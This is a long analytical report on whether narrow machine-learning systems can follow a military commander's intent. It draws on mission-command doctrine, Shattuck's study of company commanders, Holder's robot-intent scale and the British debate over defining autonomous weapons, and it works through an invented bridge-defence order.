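# Can narrow machine learning carry out a commander's intent without general intelligence?

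## What a commander's intent is, and what counts as narrow or general AI

A commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Commanders issue it with their orders so that subordinates can still act usefully when the plan no longer fits events. Doctrine writers have always had human subordinates in mind. Armed forces now also give tasks to machines that learn from data, and military writers disagree about whether these machines can work from an intent, as a lieutenant does, or can only carry out tasks that a human has derived from it.

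### Mission command and where it came from

A commander's intent is part of what English-speaking armies call mission command, in which the commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. Mission command descends from the Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"). The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces that practice to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. The reformers, among them Gerhard von Scharnhorst and later Helmuth von Moltke, saw that an officer in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff did. Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, held that no plan could be relied on past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted orders to give the objective and little else. By 1888 the German army had written the practice into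 its regulations.

The Americans copied the idea. Patterson's 1995 history of the concept, *Commander's Intent*, traces it from General Sherman's visit to Europe in 1871–72 to Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth who presented German ideas with examples from the Civil War. In the Army's first formal doctrine, published in 1905, the second paragraph of an order was headed "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". But Swift kept the commander's wider intentions for a separate letter of instruction, while the field order that moved troops in battle gave them succinct instructions to execute with little modification. In 1906 he wrote that only the staff needed to know what the commander meant to do next. A machine that executes instructions with no information about their purpose would have fitted into such an army with little trouble, but modern doctrine requires more of lower ranks.

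The 2019 manual defines mission command as the Army's approach to command and control, which lets subordinates make decisions and act on them as far as the situation allows. The 2012 definition, quoted in the Army War College's online journal War Room (2026), explicitly mentioned the commander's intent. The 2019 definition does not, but intent is still one of the seven principles of mission command, along with competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Much of the later disagreement about machines starts from the several principles that describe people and how well they know one another.

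Units have applied mission command less consistently than doctrine prescribes. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, conceded in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found it "confusing or insincere". Anyone comparing a machine with a human subordinate should therefore ask whether that human behaves as the manual describes or as soldiers in actual units do.

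### What an intent statement contains

Current U.S. joint doctrine defines a commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired military end state, and the U.S. Army repeats this definition. The intent should help subordinates get the result the commander wants "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Commanders choose the format, and the statement may have three parts.

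The purpose explains why the unit is conducting the operation, in relation to what the higher commander is trying to do. It should be broader than the "why" in the unit's mission statement. Key tasks are the significant activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state, such as holding ground or having a certain effect on the enemy. They are not assigned to particular units, and the commander gives each a purpose so that subordinates have guidance when the original concept fails. The end state is the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends, often described as the friendly force's position relative to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population.

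The Army's writers think an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, since soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Each intent also has to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up.

A commander's intent directs subordinates and also limits how far they may improvise. The Army calls improvising within those limits disciplined initiative, and the manual describes it almost as a procedure. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation. They then consider whether departing from it would further the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. They report and recommend a change if there is time, and otherwise doctrine requires them to act.

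In *Commander's Intent Redux* (2025), Rolls argues that the intent does not need its own paragraph. Canadian doctrine had no such paragraph as late as 1991 but required one by 2007, and he says this has made orders longer and added adjectives. He would put the purpose in the mission statement and give every subordinate task a purpose too. The American manual introduces its pages on intent with Field Marshal Slim's remark that the intention was the only part of his operation orders that he wrote himself. Rolls replies that Slim's "intention" was what armies now call the mission statement. His historical case looks sound for Canada, though it does not show that today's subordinates would do as well without the paragraph. If he is right, a designer could not have a machine read the intent from a single field in an order, and would have to gather it from purposes scattered through the whole document.

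### Intent, task, plan and rules of engagement

A task is work that a commander orders a particular unit to do. A plan is one of several ways of arranging tasks that might achieve the purpose. American officers call the plan's outline the concept of operations, and Canadian officers call it the scheme of manoeuvre. Rules of engagement are directives on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. Soldiers must follow both these rules and the law of war, even when they depart from the plan to serve the commander's intent.

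Rolls gives a sample order that separates most of these. A battle group has to seize two crossing points so that another battle group can pass through it and make the brigade's main attack. One company takes the first crossing while another takes the second, and a third force stands ready to exploit whichever attack goes better. Seizing a crossing is a task, and the two simultaneous attacks are the plan. The purpose is to get the other battle group across, and it stays the same if one attack stalls. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, the purpose is the enduring part of a mission, while the tasks and the method may change as the situation develops.

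From here on, this report uses a simpler, invented order as its example: *Keep the bridge closed to enemy vehicles until 18:00 so that the brigade can withdraw behind the river.* The table shows the rest of the order, which is also invented.

| Part of the order | In the invented bridge order | Who or what can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep the bridge closed to enemy vehicles until 18:00 | Any event that cuts the link between the bridge and the withdrawal |
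| Plan | Mines on the far approach, two missile teams on the near bank | Enemy action, losses, weather |
| Purpose | The brigade gets behind the river | A change in the higher commander's aims |
| End state | The brigade in position on the near bank, enemy vehicles still on the far one | A change in the higher commander's aims |
| Rules of engagement | Fire only on vehicles identified as hostile | The authority that issued them |

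The task consists of a place, a class of object, a condition and a time, all of which someone could check with a camera and a clock. The "so that" clause adds a reason, which matters as soon as anything unexpected happens.

Suppose that a battalion is still on the far bank at 18:00, when the task expires. A subordinate who knows the task's purpose keeps the bridge closed anyway. Suppose instead that enemy engineers lay a floating bridge two kilometres upstream at 16:00. The unit completes its task, because no enemy vehicle touches the original bridge, but the brigade is overrun. Or suppose that part of the brigade has to cross by the original bridge. Blowing it up at noon would close it to enemy vehicles more surely than any missile team could, but would also strand the troops the order is meant to save.

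The purpose can fail too. If the division cancels the withdrawal and decides to counterattack across the river, keeping the bridge tightly closed may hinder the attack. Rolls allows for such cases and cites them as a reason for leaders to know the purpose two levels above their own. Even then, the order leaves out much of what a sensible officer would do at the bridge, such as letting an ambulance through, because shared training and habit supply it.

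### Narrow, general and general-purpose

A narrow system is one that its developers built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Software that picks out armoured vehicles in a video feed is narrow, and so is a program that plans routes for supply trucks. General intelligence is the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks across most domains about as well as a capable human. The two terms leave a large gap between them, and a third term covers much of what now sits there. A general-purpose model is a model, usually a language model, that its developers trained on broad data and that people can use for many tasks, whether or not it counts as generally intelligent. (A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how text continues, and that people can instruct in ordinary language.)

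"Narrow" and "general" describe the breadth of a system's abilities. Autonomy is a separate property, roughly how far a machine acts without human input. A missile that finds its own target may be highly autonomous but extremely narrow.

Today's language models are not narrow under the definition. *From the Editor in Chief*, an editorial in a U.S. Army War College publication, describes how three faculty panels at the college tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in 2026 on the capstone assessment that measures senior officers' strategic thinking. Whatever their scores, these commercial systems were not built for that assessment, and it would make no sense to give it to a vehicle detector.

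Whether these models have general intelligence is harder to settle, and more test results may not settle it. The definition requires a certain level of performance across most domains, but it doesn't specify the domains or how to weigh them. A model may write a better operation order than most captains and still mishandle something a private would get right. Two people can agree on all its scores but disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because one averages the scores and the other looks for the weakest point. The weakest point matters a good deal for military use, since an enemy will look for it.

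Engineers can also put a general-purpose model to narrow use. If they let it only turn a spoken order into one of five fixed commands, the commander gets a narrow system even though the model inside it is general. So it is safer to apply the labels "narrow" and "general" to the whole system, including its sensors, software and permitted actions, than to the model alone.

### Execution, adaptation and purpose

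Writers who ask whether a machine can "follow intent" often conflate three questions: whether it can execute a task, whether it can adapt the task when it no longer serves the purpose, and whether it can set the purpose.

At the bridge, execution means recognising enemy vehicles and stopping them until 18:00. Adaptation means responding sensibly to the floating bridge upstream, which is not in the order. On the Army's account of disciplined initiative, that takes several separate abilities. The machine has to detect that the plan no longer serves its purpose, find an alternative, and work out whether the alternative stays within the commander's limits and leaves neighbouring units undisturbed. Setting the purpose would mean deciding whether the brigade should withdraw at all, and what losses to accept at the bridge so that it can escape.

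The US Army Transformation and Training Command's *Mission Command*, a list of research questions with summaries of officers' papers, contains an example of the confusion. In one of the papers, from 2020, Lieutenant Colonel Eric Steele suggests that commanders could exercise mission command over swarms of aerial robots by issuing mission-type orders as "pre-programmed mission profiles or AI-enhanced algorithms". But the US Army defines mission orders as directives that emphasise the results to attain and leave out how to attain them. A pre-programmed profile mostly describes how to carry out a task. It may work very well for that purpose, but it only demonstrates execution, so any claim about adaptation has to rest on what the algorithms add.

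Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, do mean adaptation. They imagine a soldier giving an autonomous swarm an objective, an expanded purpose and any limits, which the swarm then carries out and can report how likely it is to succeed. They say the algorithm and the soldier must share a set of contextual reference points, and they want the Army to collect such references as data. Human officers build up their common references over years of exercises, map problems and historical cases, and whether stored data can provide the same understanding to a machine is nearly the whole question. Jensen and Kwon report no trial in which such data was enough.

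In their scheme, the soldier still sets the purpose. Doctrine reserves that role for commanders partly for reasons unrelated to ability. Commanders write their intent personally, and they may delegate authority but never responsibility. However, setting a purpose is hard to separate from carrying one out, because subordinates set their own intents within their commander's. A company commander who pulls one missile team off the bridge and sends it upstream has adapted the company's task and also given that team a new purpose. A machine that redirected its subordinate machines would also be setting their purpose.

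The answer matters because intent is most attractive where communications are worst. A jammed or distant unit or drone cannot ask for new instructions. In a 2021 paper on the US Army Transformation and Training Command list, Captain Nathanial Catt describes two mistakes people make about trust. They may rely on a system that does not deserve it, or leave a reliable one unused. If narrow systems suffice, armed forces can delegate the use of force widely now, with machines they already know how to build, and holding back would be Catt's second mistake. If they do not, the delegation may look sound in every rehearsed case and then fail in the unforeseen situations that commanders write an intent to cover.

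## How human subordinates infer and follow an intent

Human subordinates already work from a commander's intent, so their performance is the obvious standard for a machine that would do the same. Armies seldom measure that performance, but when one American researcher did, trained officers often misjudged what their commander wanted, even though they had the intent in writing.

### Explicit and implicit intent

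Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence scientists. In 1996 they defined command and control as "the establishment of common intent to achieve co-ordinated action", and they set out what that involves in a chapter of *The Operational Art* (2006). They use "intent" to mean an aim together with everything it connotes. Explicit intent is the part the commander puts into words, including any later clarification. Implicit intent is the part the commander leaves unsaid to save time, assuming that subordinates understand it. Intent becomes common when the commander and subordinates share the explicit part and at least as much of the implicit part as matters to the operation.

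Implicit intent narrows a subordinate's options but may leave several open. Pigeau and McCann imagine a space that contains every possible solution to a military problem. Law, professional standards and ethics set boundaries that rule out most of it. The commander's intent is a smaller region within what remains, and it may include several different actions. Pigeau and McCann expect subordinates to misread an intent more often when it lies close to one of the boundaries.

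The bridge order is eighteen words long, and a unit holding the bridge would need to know much more than they contain to act sensibly. If enemy soldiers drive up to the far end in a truck captured from the brigade, the order doesn't specify whether it counts as an enemy vehicle. If an armoured car arrives with its crew plainly trying to surrender, the law of war forbids firing on them, but the unit still has to keep the car off the bridge. A missile would stop a supply lorry that appears at 15:00, but a team with two missiles left ought to consider the tanks that may come at 17:00. And if the unit sends a team upstream, it should know from professional habit to warn the neighbour whose flank that team was covering.

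The order also does not specify how many soldiers the unit should be prepared to lose for another half-hour at the bridge. Two commanders could sign the same eighteen words and differ on that number. A subordinate who has served under one of them may have learned what losses he would accept by seeing what he praised and punished.

A commander could write some of this down. But each addition raises new questions (how sure must the gunner be that the truck is a captured one?), and in *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, Pigeau and McCann point out that people must at some point stop elaborating and act. Civilian employers also depend on what they leave unstated. When union members work to rule, they perform only the duties that their employer has written down. Pigeau and McCann observe that this is an effective way to obstruct production, because most businesses rely on their workers to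 solve small problems that no rule covers. Their article assumes that only humans command.

On this account, commanders share explicit intent mainly through dialogue, and implicit intent through socialisation, the long process of training and serving together. By 2006 Pigeau and McCann had come to think that both were necessary but not enough. Subordinates must also be similarly good at reasoning, for times when they can't reach the commander, and similarly committed to the mission. A machine could therefore understand the words of an order perfectly and still fail one or more of the other conditions.

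Armies that fight in coalitions have some experience of subordinates who lack the shared background. In *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), the Canadian defence scientist Keith Stewart quotes a general with long multinational experience, who told British researchers that mission command tends to produce chaos among people who don't really understand it, so coalitions generally fall back on detailed orders. A commander with a machine as a subordinate might reasonably do the same, but detailed orders are the first thing to fail when the situation changes.

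Even the explicit part of an intent often contains less than doctrine requires. Stewart summarises a review by the psychologist Gary Klein of 35 intent statements that American commanders wrote during field exercises in the early 1990s. Only eight mentioned the higher-level goals that the mission served, while more than a third of the overall content described the plan, which the order already gave elsewhere. Klein thought the exercises might be partly to blame, since they had no division or corps above the players. But if commanders also leave out these goals in other settings, a machine that read only the intent statement would often not find them.

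### Shattuck's test of four battalions

*Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) describes an experiment by Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Shattuck, a professor at West Point, to find out how often company commanders would do what their battalion commander intended once the plan no longer applied. Four active-duty U.S. battalions took part: two armour, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry squadron. Each supplied its commander and four company commanders. The battalion commanders and their operations officers knew that the research concerned intent, but the company commanders thought it was an exercise in writing orders.

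Each battalion commander received a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The scenario came from the Army's National Training Center. Each battalion's staff had a week to write its own full order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

An investigator read all these orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion, each describing a situation for which the orders were inadequate. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their task, though they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, they had completed the task easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck says the battalion commander's intent statement held enough information to guide a response in both cases. The battalion commanders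 first said what they expected each company commander to do. The company commanders then said how they would respond, and the battalion commanders compared these answers with their expectations.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 percent. Shattuck considered six of the 17 doubtful. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". If these six are not counted as matches, the rate falls to 11 in 32, or 34 percent.

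The coincidences matter for testing machines because a tester who looked only at the final decision would have scored all three as successes, though the same reasoning could easily go wrong in the next case.

Officers whose decisions matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion order and its intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Most of the others didn't mention the intent. One proposed to reposition his company though there was no time, and the enemy would have hit its flank as it moved. A few refused to act without more information. Some had the facts about enemy units but didn't consider them when assessing the battle, and some stuck to their assigned mission while a nearby event endangered the whole battalion's purpose. Some company commanders disagreed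 with their battalion commander about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

Only some of these failures concern understanding another person's mind. Overlooking the time a manoeuvre needs is an error of calculation, and a simple planning program might have caught it. Failing to see that a neighbouring unit's crisis has changed the purpose of one's own task is much closer to what people mean when they say that following intent requires understanding.

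The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck saw no sign that those who had served longer did better. This seems to conflict with the idea that implicit intent builds up through time spent together. But with 16 officers, he could have detected only a strong effect. The officers had also all attended the same army's schools, so even the newest already shared much of the background.

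The small sample makes the headline figure uncertain too. Treating the 32 episodes as independent gives 95 percent confidence intervals of about 36 to 69 percent around the 53 percent figure and about 20 to 52 percent around the 34 percent figure. The real uncertainty is larger, because each officer answered twice and four officers shared each battalion commander. The officers also only described what they would do, and nobody played out the consequences, so a mismatch shows that two officers disagreed but not whether the disagreement would have affected the battle.

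Stewart raises a more serious problem with the meaning of "match". The battalion commanders appear to have judged whether a subordinate chose the course of action they would have chosen themselves. They were not asked whether the answer fell within the bounds of their intent, and some of the 15 rejected answers may have done so. By that looser test, the three answers "along the right lines" look like successes. Adding them to the 11 firm matches gives 14 of 32, or 44 percent, and nobody knows how many of the rejected answers would also pass.

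Stewart connects this with a distinction David Alberts and Richard Hayes drew between armies. In a "problem-solving" army, orders lead subordinates towards one solution, while in a "problem-bounding" army they set limits within which subordinates look for their own. Alberts and Hayes classed the American army as problem-solving and the British as problem-bounding. A survey by A. D. Firth loosely fits this classification. He asked 30 officers from each army whether their task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them. More than 80 percent of the British officers chose the intent, compared with only 40 percent of the Americans, and none of the British chose the task. The evidence isn't conclusive, as Stewart acknowledges, because the studies he compares collected their data in different ways.

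However, the distinction affects what engineers would have to build. A machine needs a detailed model of its commander to reproduce the commander's own choice, but it only has to know the commander's bounds to stay within them, although Pigeau and McCann's account suggests that many of those bounds are unwritten.

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, group the battalion with air traffic control and nuclear power plant control rooms. In each, a remote supervisor gives plans to people on the spot. The plans don't cover everything that happens there, so the local actors have to adapt them based on what they understand of the supervisor's intent. The difficulty that Shattuck measured therefore arises wherever someone plans at a distance, and a machine in the local actor's place would face it too.

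### Teaching the unstated part

Deliberate training might produce shared intent even if time together doesn't reliably do so. In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) tested a cargo-pocket-sized folding card that guides a leader through a short discussion with subordinates. The leader describes a scenario, then changes it with a series of "what if" questions. Subordinates say what they would do and why, and the leader explains whether that fits the intent and why.

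The researchers tried it with 166 soldiers in 49 teams at three locations. Some teams consisted of a real company commander with his or her own platoon leaders and sergeants. Others were captains on a course, whom the researchers grouped at random under a randomly chosen "company commander". After about 25 minutes of instruction, each team spent 45 to 75 minutes on one tactical scenario and one social one. In a sample non-combat scenario for the card, a soldier back from leave has seen a comrade's wife flirting in a bar, and asks his leader whether to tell the comrade, whose marriage is already in trouble. The stated intent is "Mission first. People always", which by itself gives the leader little guidance.

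Seventy percent of the participants reported learning something about the acting leader's intent, and they rated the exercise more highly than the others did. Subordinates' questionnaire answers agreed more closely with their leader's after the session than before it, and the teams' cohesion scores rose. The leaders varied a good deal in how well they ran the discussion.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from spending an hour in conversation, or from answering similar questions twice. Orvis and colleagues also measured agreement on a questionnaire they had written themselves, not decisions in a changed situation, as Shattuck did. Still, the method is interesting because the leader conveys implicit intent by working through cases and giving reasons, without stating a general rule, and the subordinates extend the pattern. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to collect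 similar material as data for machines. A human team can learn a lot from an hour of cases because its members already know what a marriage is and what a sergeant may properly say about one. The study doesn't estimate how many cases a learner without that knowledge would need.

Commanders can also improve the written part by stating their priorities. In *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (2017), Eric Holder of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues (2007) in which some intent statements prescribed particular courses of action and others listed the commander's priorities, such as how to weigh risk and cost. The lists of priorities led to better shared interpretation and adaptation. Holder thinks transparent priorities could also guide robots and let operators follow what the robots are doing.

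### A scale for robots

Holder wrote his report to work out what soldiers would mean by intent if they gave spoken orders to a robot. He drew up seven types of behaviour from the research literature and conversations with practitioners, and ordered them roughly by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge each requires.

| Type of behaviour | Example | What the robot needs beyond the words |
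|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic commands | Go to a waypoint and watch | A list of commands, a route, a map |
| 2. Ambiguous references | Go behind the parked car | Which car, and "behind" from whose point of view |
| 3. Performance conditions | Go there undetected | Terrain, cover, who could see it from where |
| 4. Determining its own tasks | Search the buildings in an area for threats | What counts as a threat here, where to look and for how long |
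| 5. Adapting the assignment | Break off a task to recover a casualty | Which tasks take priority, the phases of the mission, signs that the plan has failed |
| 6. Working with several humans | Take information and requests from a whole team | Who has which role, and whose input comes first |
| 7. No consistent human input | Stay on duty with an end state and choose tasks to serve it | A model of risks and rewards, and of when to protect itself |

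In types 1 to 3, a human still tells the robot what to do, and the robot has some freedom over how to do it. Holder argues that a real test of intent starts only at type 4, where the robot has to go beyond the information in its task. If a robot in a demonstration takes a covered route to a waypoint after someone tells it to stay hidden, it has not yet followed an intent on Holder's scale.

In the bridge example, watching the far approach is a basic command. Deciding which stretches of river to watch to protect the withdrawal is type 4. Reacting to the floating bridge upstream is type 5, as are the tasks Shattuck gave his company commanders in both situation reports. Because he tested humans near the top of the scale, any comparison between their 34 or 53 percent and a robot's success rate on simpler orders should be made cautiously.

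Holder proposed the scale without running trials. He acknowledges that developers may find some of the lower types harder to build than some of the higher ones, and that Type 6 hardly fits on the scale, because a robot can take even basic commands from several people. He also assumed that no robot would have authority to use lethal force, so the scale does not cover the missile teams at the bridge. A robot with that authority, he wrote, would need far more reasoning about which target comes first, what else a shot might hit and whether to capture instead of kill.

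Holder did not expect robots to be able to use much implicit intent in the near term, or to need it. Developers would have to turn the essential parts into rules, such as always giving priority to helping casualties, and make up for the missing background with more explicit instruction. He also warned that soldiers might spend so much effort preparing the robot that it would not be worth having. He wrote in 2017, before language models could take in an order and volumes of doctrine as text, so his forecast deserves less weight today than his account of what each type of behaviour requires.

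### The standard for a machine

In Shattuck's study, company commanders gave the expected answer in between a third and just over half of the cases, even though they had years of shared doctrine and a week to study the order. Human understanding therefore doesn't guarantee that a subordinate will do what the commander wants, which weakens the common argument for requiring near-human understanding in machines. It would be more reasonable to ask whether a machine does as well as a company commander in the same situations, with the battalion commander judging both whether its answer matches the expected one and whether it falls within the intent.

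However, a match rate counts all mistakes equally. One of the officers' mistakes would have exposed a company to attack from the flank. But an experienced commander would recognise all the mistakes Shattuck describes, and armies have built their routines around catching such mistakes. Subordinates brief their plans back and rehearse them, and the commander visits to check. Training also kept the officers' answers within a range of things that officers do. A machine with the same match rate might make errors outside that range, such as treating the surrendering crew as a target because "closed" was the only condition it had. Battalion commanders have no experience of where such errors tend to occur, and their existing checks may not catch them.

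Machines may also make more similar errors than people do. The company commanders in Shattuck's study made different mistakes, so the others in a battalion could sometimes make up for one officer's error. Twenty vehicles running the same software could all misread the same report in the same way at once.

Some of the officers would not act without more information. Shattuck counts this as a failing, which it is in a fast battle, but such an officer at least knows he is unsure and tells someone. Holder assumes that a robot can ask its human for clarification, and adds that it would first have to recognize that it needs to ask and identify what is unclear. This ability is separate from interpreting the order. A detector that labels the captured truck as friendly with high confidence gives nobody a reason to check. If jamming has cut the link, even a machine that detects its own uncertainty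 cannot ask anyone, so the commander has to instruct it beforehand whether to stop a vehicle it cannot confidently identify or let it across.

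## The argument that following intent requires near-human understanding

The British Ministry of Defence once defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and it did not expect such a machine in the foreseeable future. Scholars of war have made the argument behind this definition at greater length. They argue that commanders write an intent for events that nobody planned for, that coping with such events takes something like human understanding, and that machines that learn from data do not have it.

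### The British definition and its critics

One version of the definition appeared in the ministry's August 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, the doctrine described fully autonomous weapon systems as "machines with the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could decide on a course of action without human oversight or control. The wording about intent must be older than the doctrine, since Watts cites an April 2016 objection to it.

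Under this definition, a weapon could find and attack targets by itself and still not count as autonomous. The 2017 doctrine classed the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, as "automated", yet Watts notes that once its crew switch it to automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. The American definition would cover such a weapon, because it requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets without further human input after activation.

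Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, objected that the ministry's definition set an unattainable standard for autonomy. Its *Shifting definitions* (2018) says the government could announce that it had no plans to acquire autonomous weapons, which sounded restrained, while remaining free to give its weapons more and more autonomy. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also criticised the definition in April 2018, calling it "clearly out of step" with those of other countries, and wanted it changed within eight months. Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports that the peers also feared unclear language could lead Britain into "an ill-considered drift" towards more autonomous weapons.

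The government refused to amend the definition, but a ministry concept note that year softened it. An annex distinguished three uses of the word "autonomous". In technical contexts, the word might apply even to a simple mechanical device. In ethical and legal contexts, it implies agency, and the ministry placed its own definition in this category. The third use, which the annex called "more useful", treats autonomy as a relative capability to accomplish a task. Article 36 welcomed the change as subtle but significant.

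The ministry had withdrawn the 2017 doctrine by April 2023 and had not settled on another definition by the end of that year. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of a second Lords committee's report, the ministry's reason was that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and hinder international talks. The peers saw no good reason why Britain couldn't adopt a flexible definition, as other states had, and recommended separate ones for fully and partially autonomous weapons. The ministry did have a scale of autonomy, published in 2022. Its top level is a system that "makes independent decisions within human-defined goals", with no requirement that the system understand those goals.

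The critics had a strong case about the definition's effect on policy, but it does not refute the argument behind the definition. Watts thought that requiring machines to understand intent set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar. That is a good reason not to define autonomy this way, since machines far below the bar already need rules, but it is no reason to think that those machines can follow an intent.

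### The argument and its advocates

The argument has four premises. First, war produces situations that the commander did not foresee when giving an order. Second, acting well in them means inferring what the commander would want. Third, that inference is abductive and draws on wide knowledge of the world. Fourth, machine learning generalises only to cases like those in its training data. If all four are true, a machine that learned its task from data will fail in exactly the situations that the commander wrote the intent to cover.

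Abduction is inference from a surprising observation to the explanation that best accounts for it. Logicians contrast it with deduction and induction, and the invented bridge order can illustrate all three. The rules of engagement allow fire only on vehicles identified as hostile, and nobody has identified this one, so the gunner deduces that he must hold fire. Predicting that the next column on the far road will probably drive straight towards the bridge, because ninety-five of the last hundred did, is induction. Now suppose a column leaves the road two kilometres early and turns towards the river, with long loads on its trucks. An officer who concludes that enemy engineers mean to build a floating bridge is using abduction.

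Hunter and Bowen (2023), two scholars of international relations, make the strictest version of the argument in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*. They hold that the nature of war demands decisions based on abductive logic, while machine learning relies on inductive logic. Because the two "are not interchangeable", they argue, neither more data nor more computing power can solve the problem. They apply this to tactical command as well as strategy. In their notes, they agree with two other writers that the board game Go does not resemble strategy. But those writers seem to allow AI some tactical skill, and Hunter and Bowen call their argument "not pessimistic enough" because it does not examine the logical basis of AI's decisions. They don't suggest waiting for general AI either, since they consider it science fiction and know of no research that could lead to it.

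They say Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI* first inspired their paper. In an interview with Mind Matters (2021), Larson said that induction cannot deal with exceptions, so anything new is a major problem for an inductive system. His example was a system that assumes all swans are white and then encounters a black Australian swan.

Hunter and Bowen also appeal to a mathematical limit, undecidability, which they call "the biggest hurdle we identify". A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. They cite a proof by Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019, *Magic*) that any such program can be built inside a game of Magic: The Gathering. The first player is certain to win if and only if the program stops, so playing perfectly is at least as hard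 as the halting problem. War is at least as complex as a card game, so it may well face the same limit. But the proof limits human players just as much, unless people can solve problems that no procedure can, which nobody has shown. People still play Magic quite well without playing it perfectly. Undecidability rules out perfect command by people as well as machines, so it gives no reason to prefer a human commander.

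James Johnson, a political scientist, reaches a similar conclusion from the work of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned military theorist. Boyd described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that Boyd gave most weight to orientation, the outlook that a person forms from heredity, culture, experience and unfolding events. He says speed was never the main point, although enthusiasts for military AI like the loop because a machine could run through it faster than an enemy. Orientation affects both what people notice and what they decide to do about it. For example, an officer who has taken part in a river crossing recognizes that long loads on trucks are significant before any analysis begins.

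Johnson argues that machines can observe and act quickly but have no orientation. People, he says, meet new situations with abduction, introspection, and rules of thumb from experience. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules of thumb from training data, but these become unreliable where data is sparse or an enemy has corrupted it. Johnson is less careful about the logic than Hunter and Bowen. At one point he describes induction as inference from general rules, which is how most textbooks define deduction.

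Johnson also makes an argument about organisations, separate from the one about logic. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and whose processes are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one spreads quickly to the next. Complexity favours letting people on the spot decide, while tight coupling favours central control, so a system with both properties cannot fully adopt either approach. Johnson classes machine-learning algorithms as tightly coupled. An army that adds many of them to a complex battle may therefore weaken the case for mission command, even if each one works as designed.

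### Situations the order did not foresee

Nobody in this debate denies the premise that war is full of surprises, and it is surely true of an operation that lasts days. *Meaningful human command* (2023) quotes Clausewitz's remark that no model of the art of war can support a commander at all times, because talent operates outside the rules. Johnson also draws on Clausewitz, noting that a commander acts against an opponent who reacts.

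But armies also assign tasks that last seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that important events the commander did not foresee occur at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one in *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10). A unit that holds the bridge from noon until 18:00 has a 45 percent chance of meeting such an event. For a missile in the last thirty seconds of its flight, the chance is less than one in a thousand. A designer could reasonably ignore unforeseen events for the missile but not for the unit.

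Short tasks are less safe than this suggests if there are many of them. For a thousand such missiles, the last thirty seconds of flight add up to more than eight hours, and the chance that at least one missile meets an unforeseen event in that time is about 57 percent. A short duration also protects less well against an enemy than against accidents, because an enemy who learns how the missile recognises its target will try to arrange a surprise for those thirty seconds.

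Johnson would not exempt even routine work from the need for near-human understanding. He argues that standard procedures and logistics can still lead to deaths in dense urban fighting, and that small tactical decisions can have strategic effects. The harm that mistakes in short tasks may cause is a reason to demand high reliability, but it doesn't show that a machine needs to understand the commander's intent to be that reliable.

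### Inferring what the commander would want

A subordinate who meets something unforeseen can sometimes ask the commander, or stop and wait, instead of inferring what the commander wants. Engineers can build a machine to do the same. A human then does the interpreting, and the machine only has to detect when to hand over the decision.

A machine can ask for instructions only if its communications link works. A Breaking Defense (2019) article on automated command lists failed communications with headquarters among the reasons junior leaders have to improvise. Stopping is safe only if inaction does little harm. A reconnaissance drone that no longer understands its situation can fly home, and the army loses some pictures. But if the missile teams at the bridge stop work at 16:00 because something odd has happened, enemy vehicles may drive across, which is the outcome the commander most wanted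 to prevent. Engineers can choose a default for each kind of failure in advance, but they then have to predict the kinds of failure, even if they don't have to predict the particular events.

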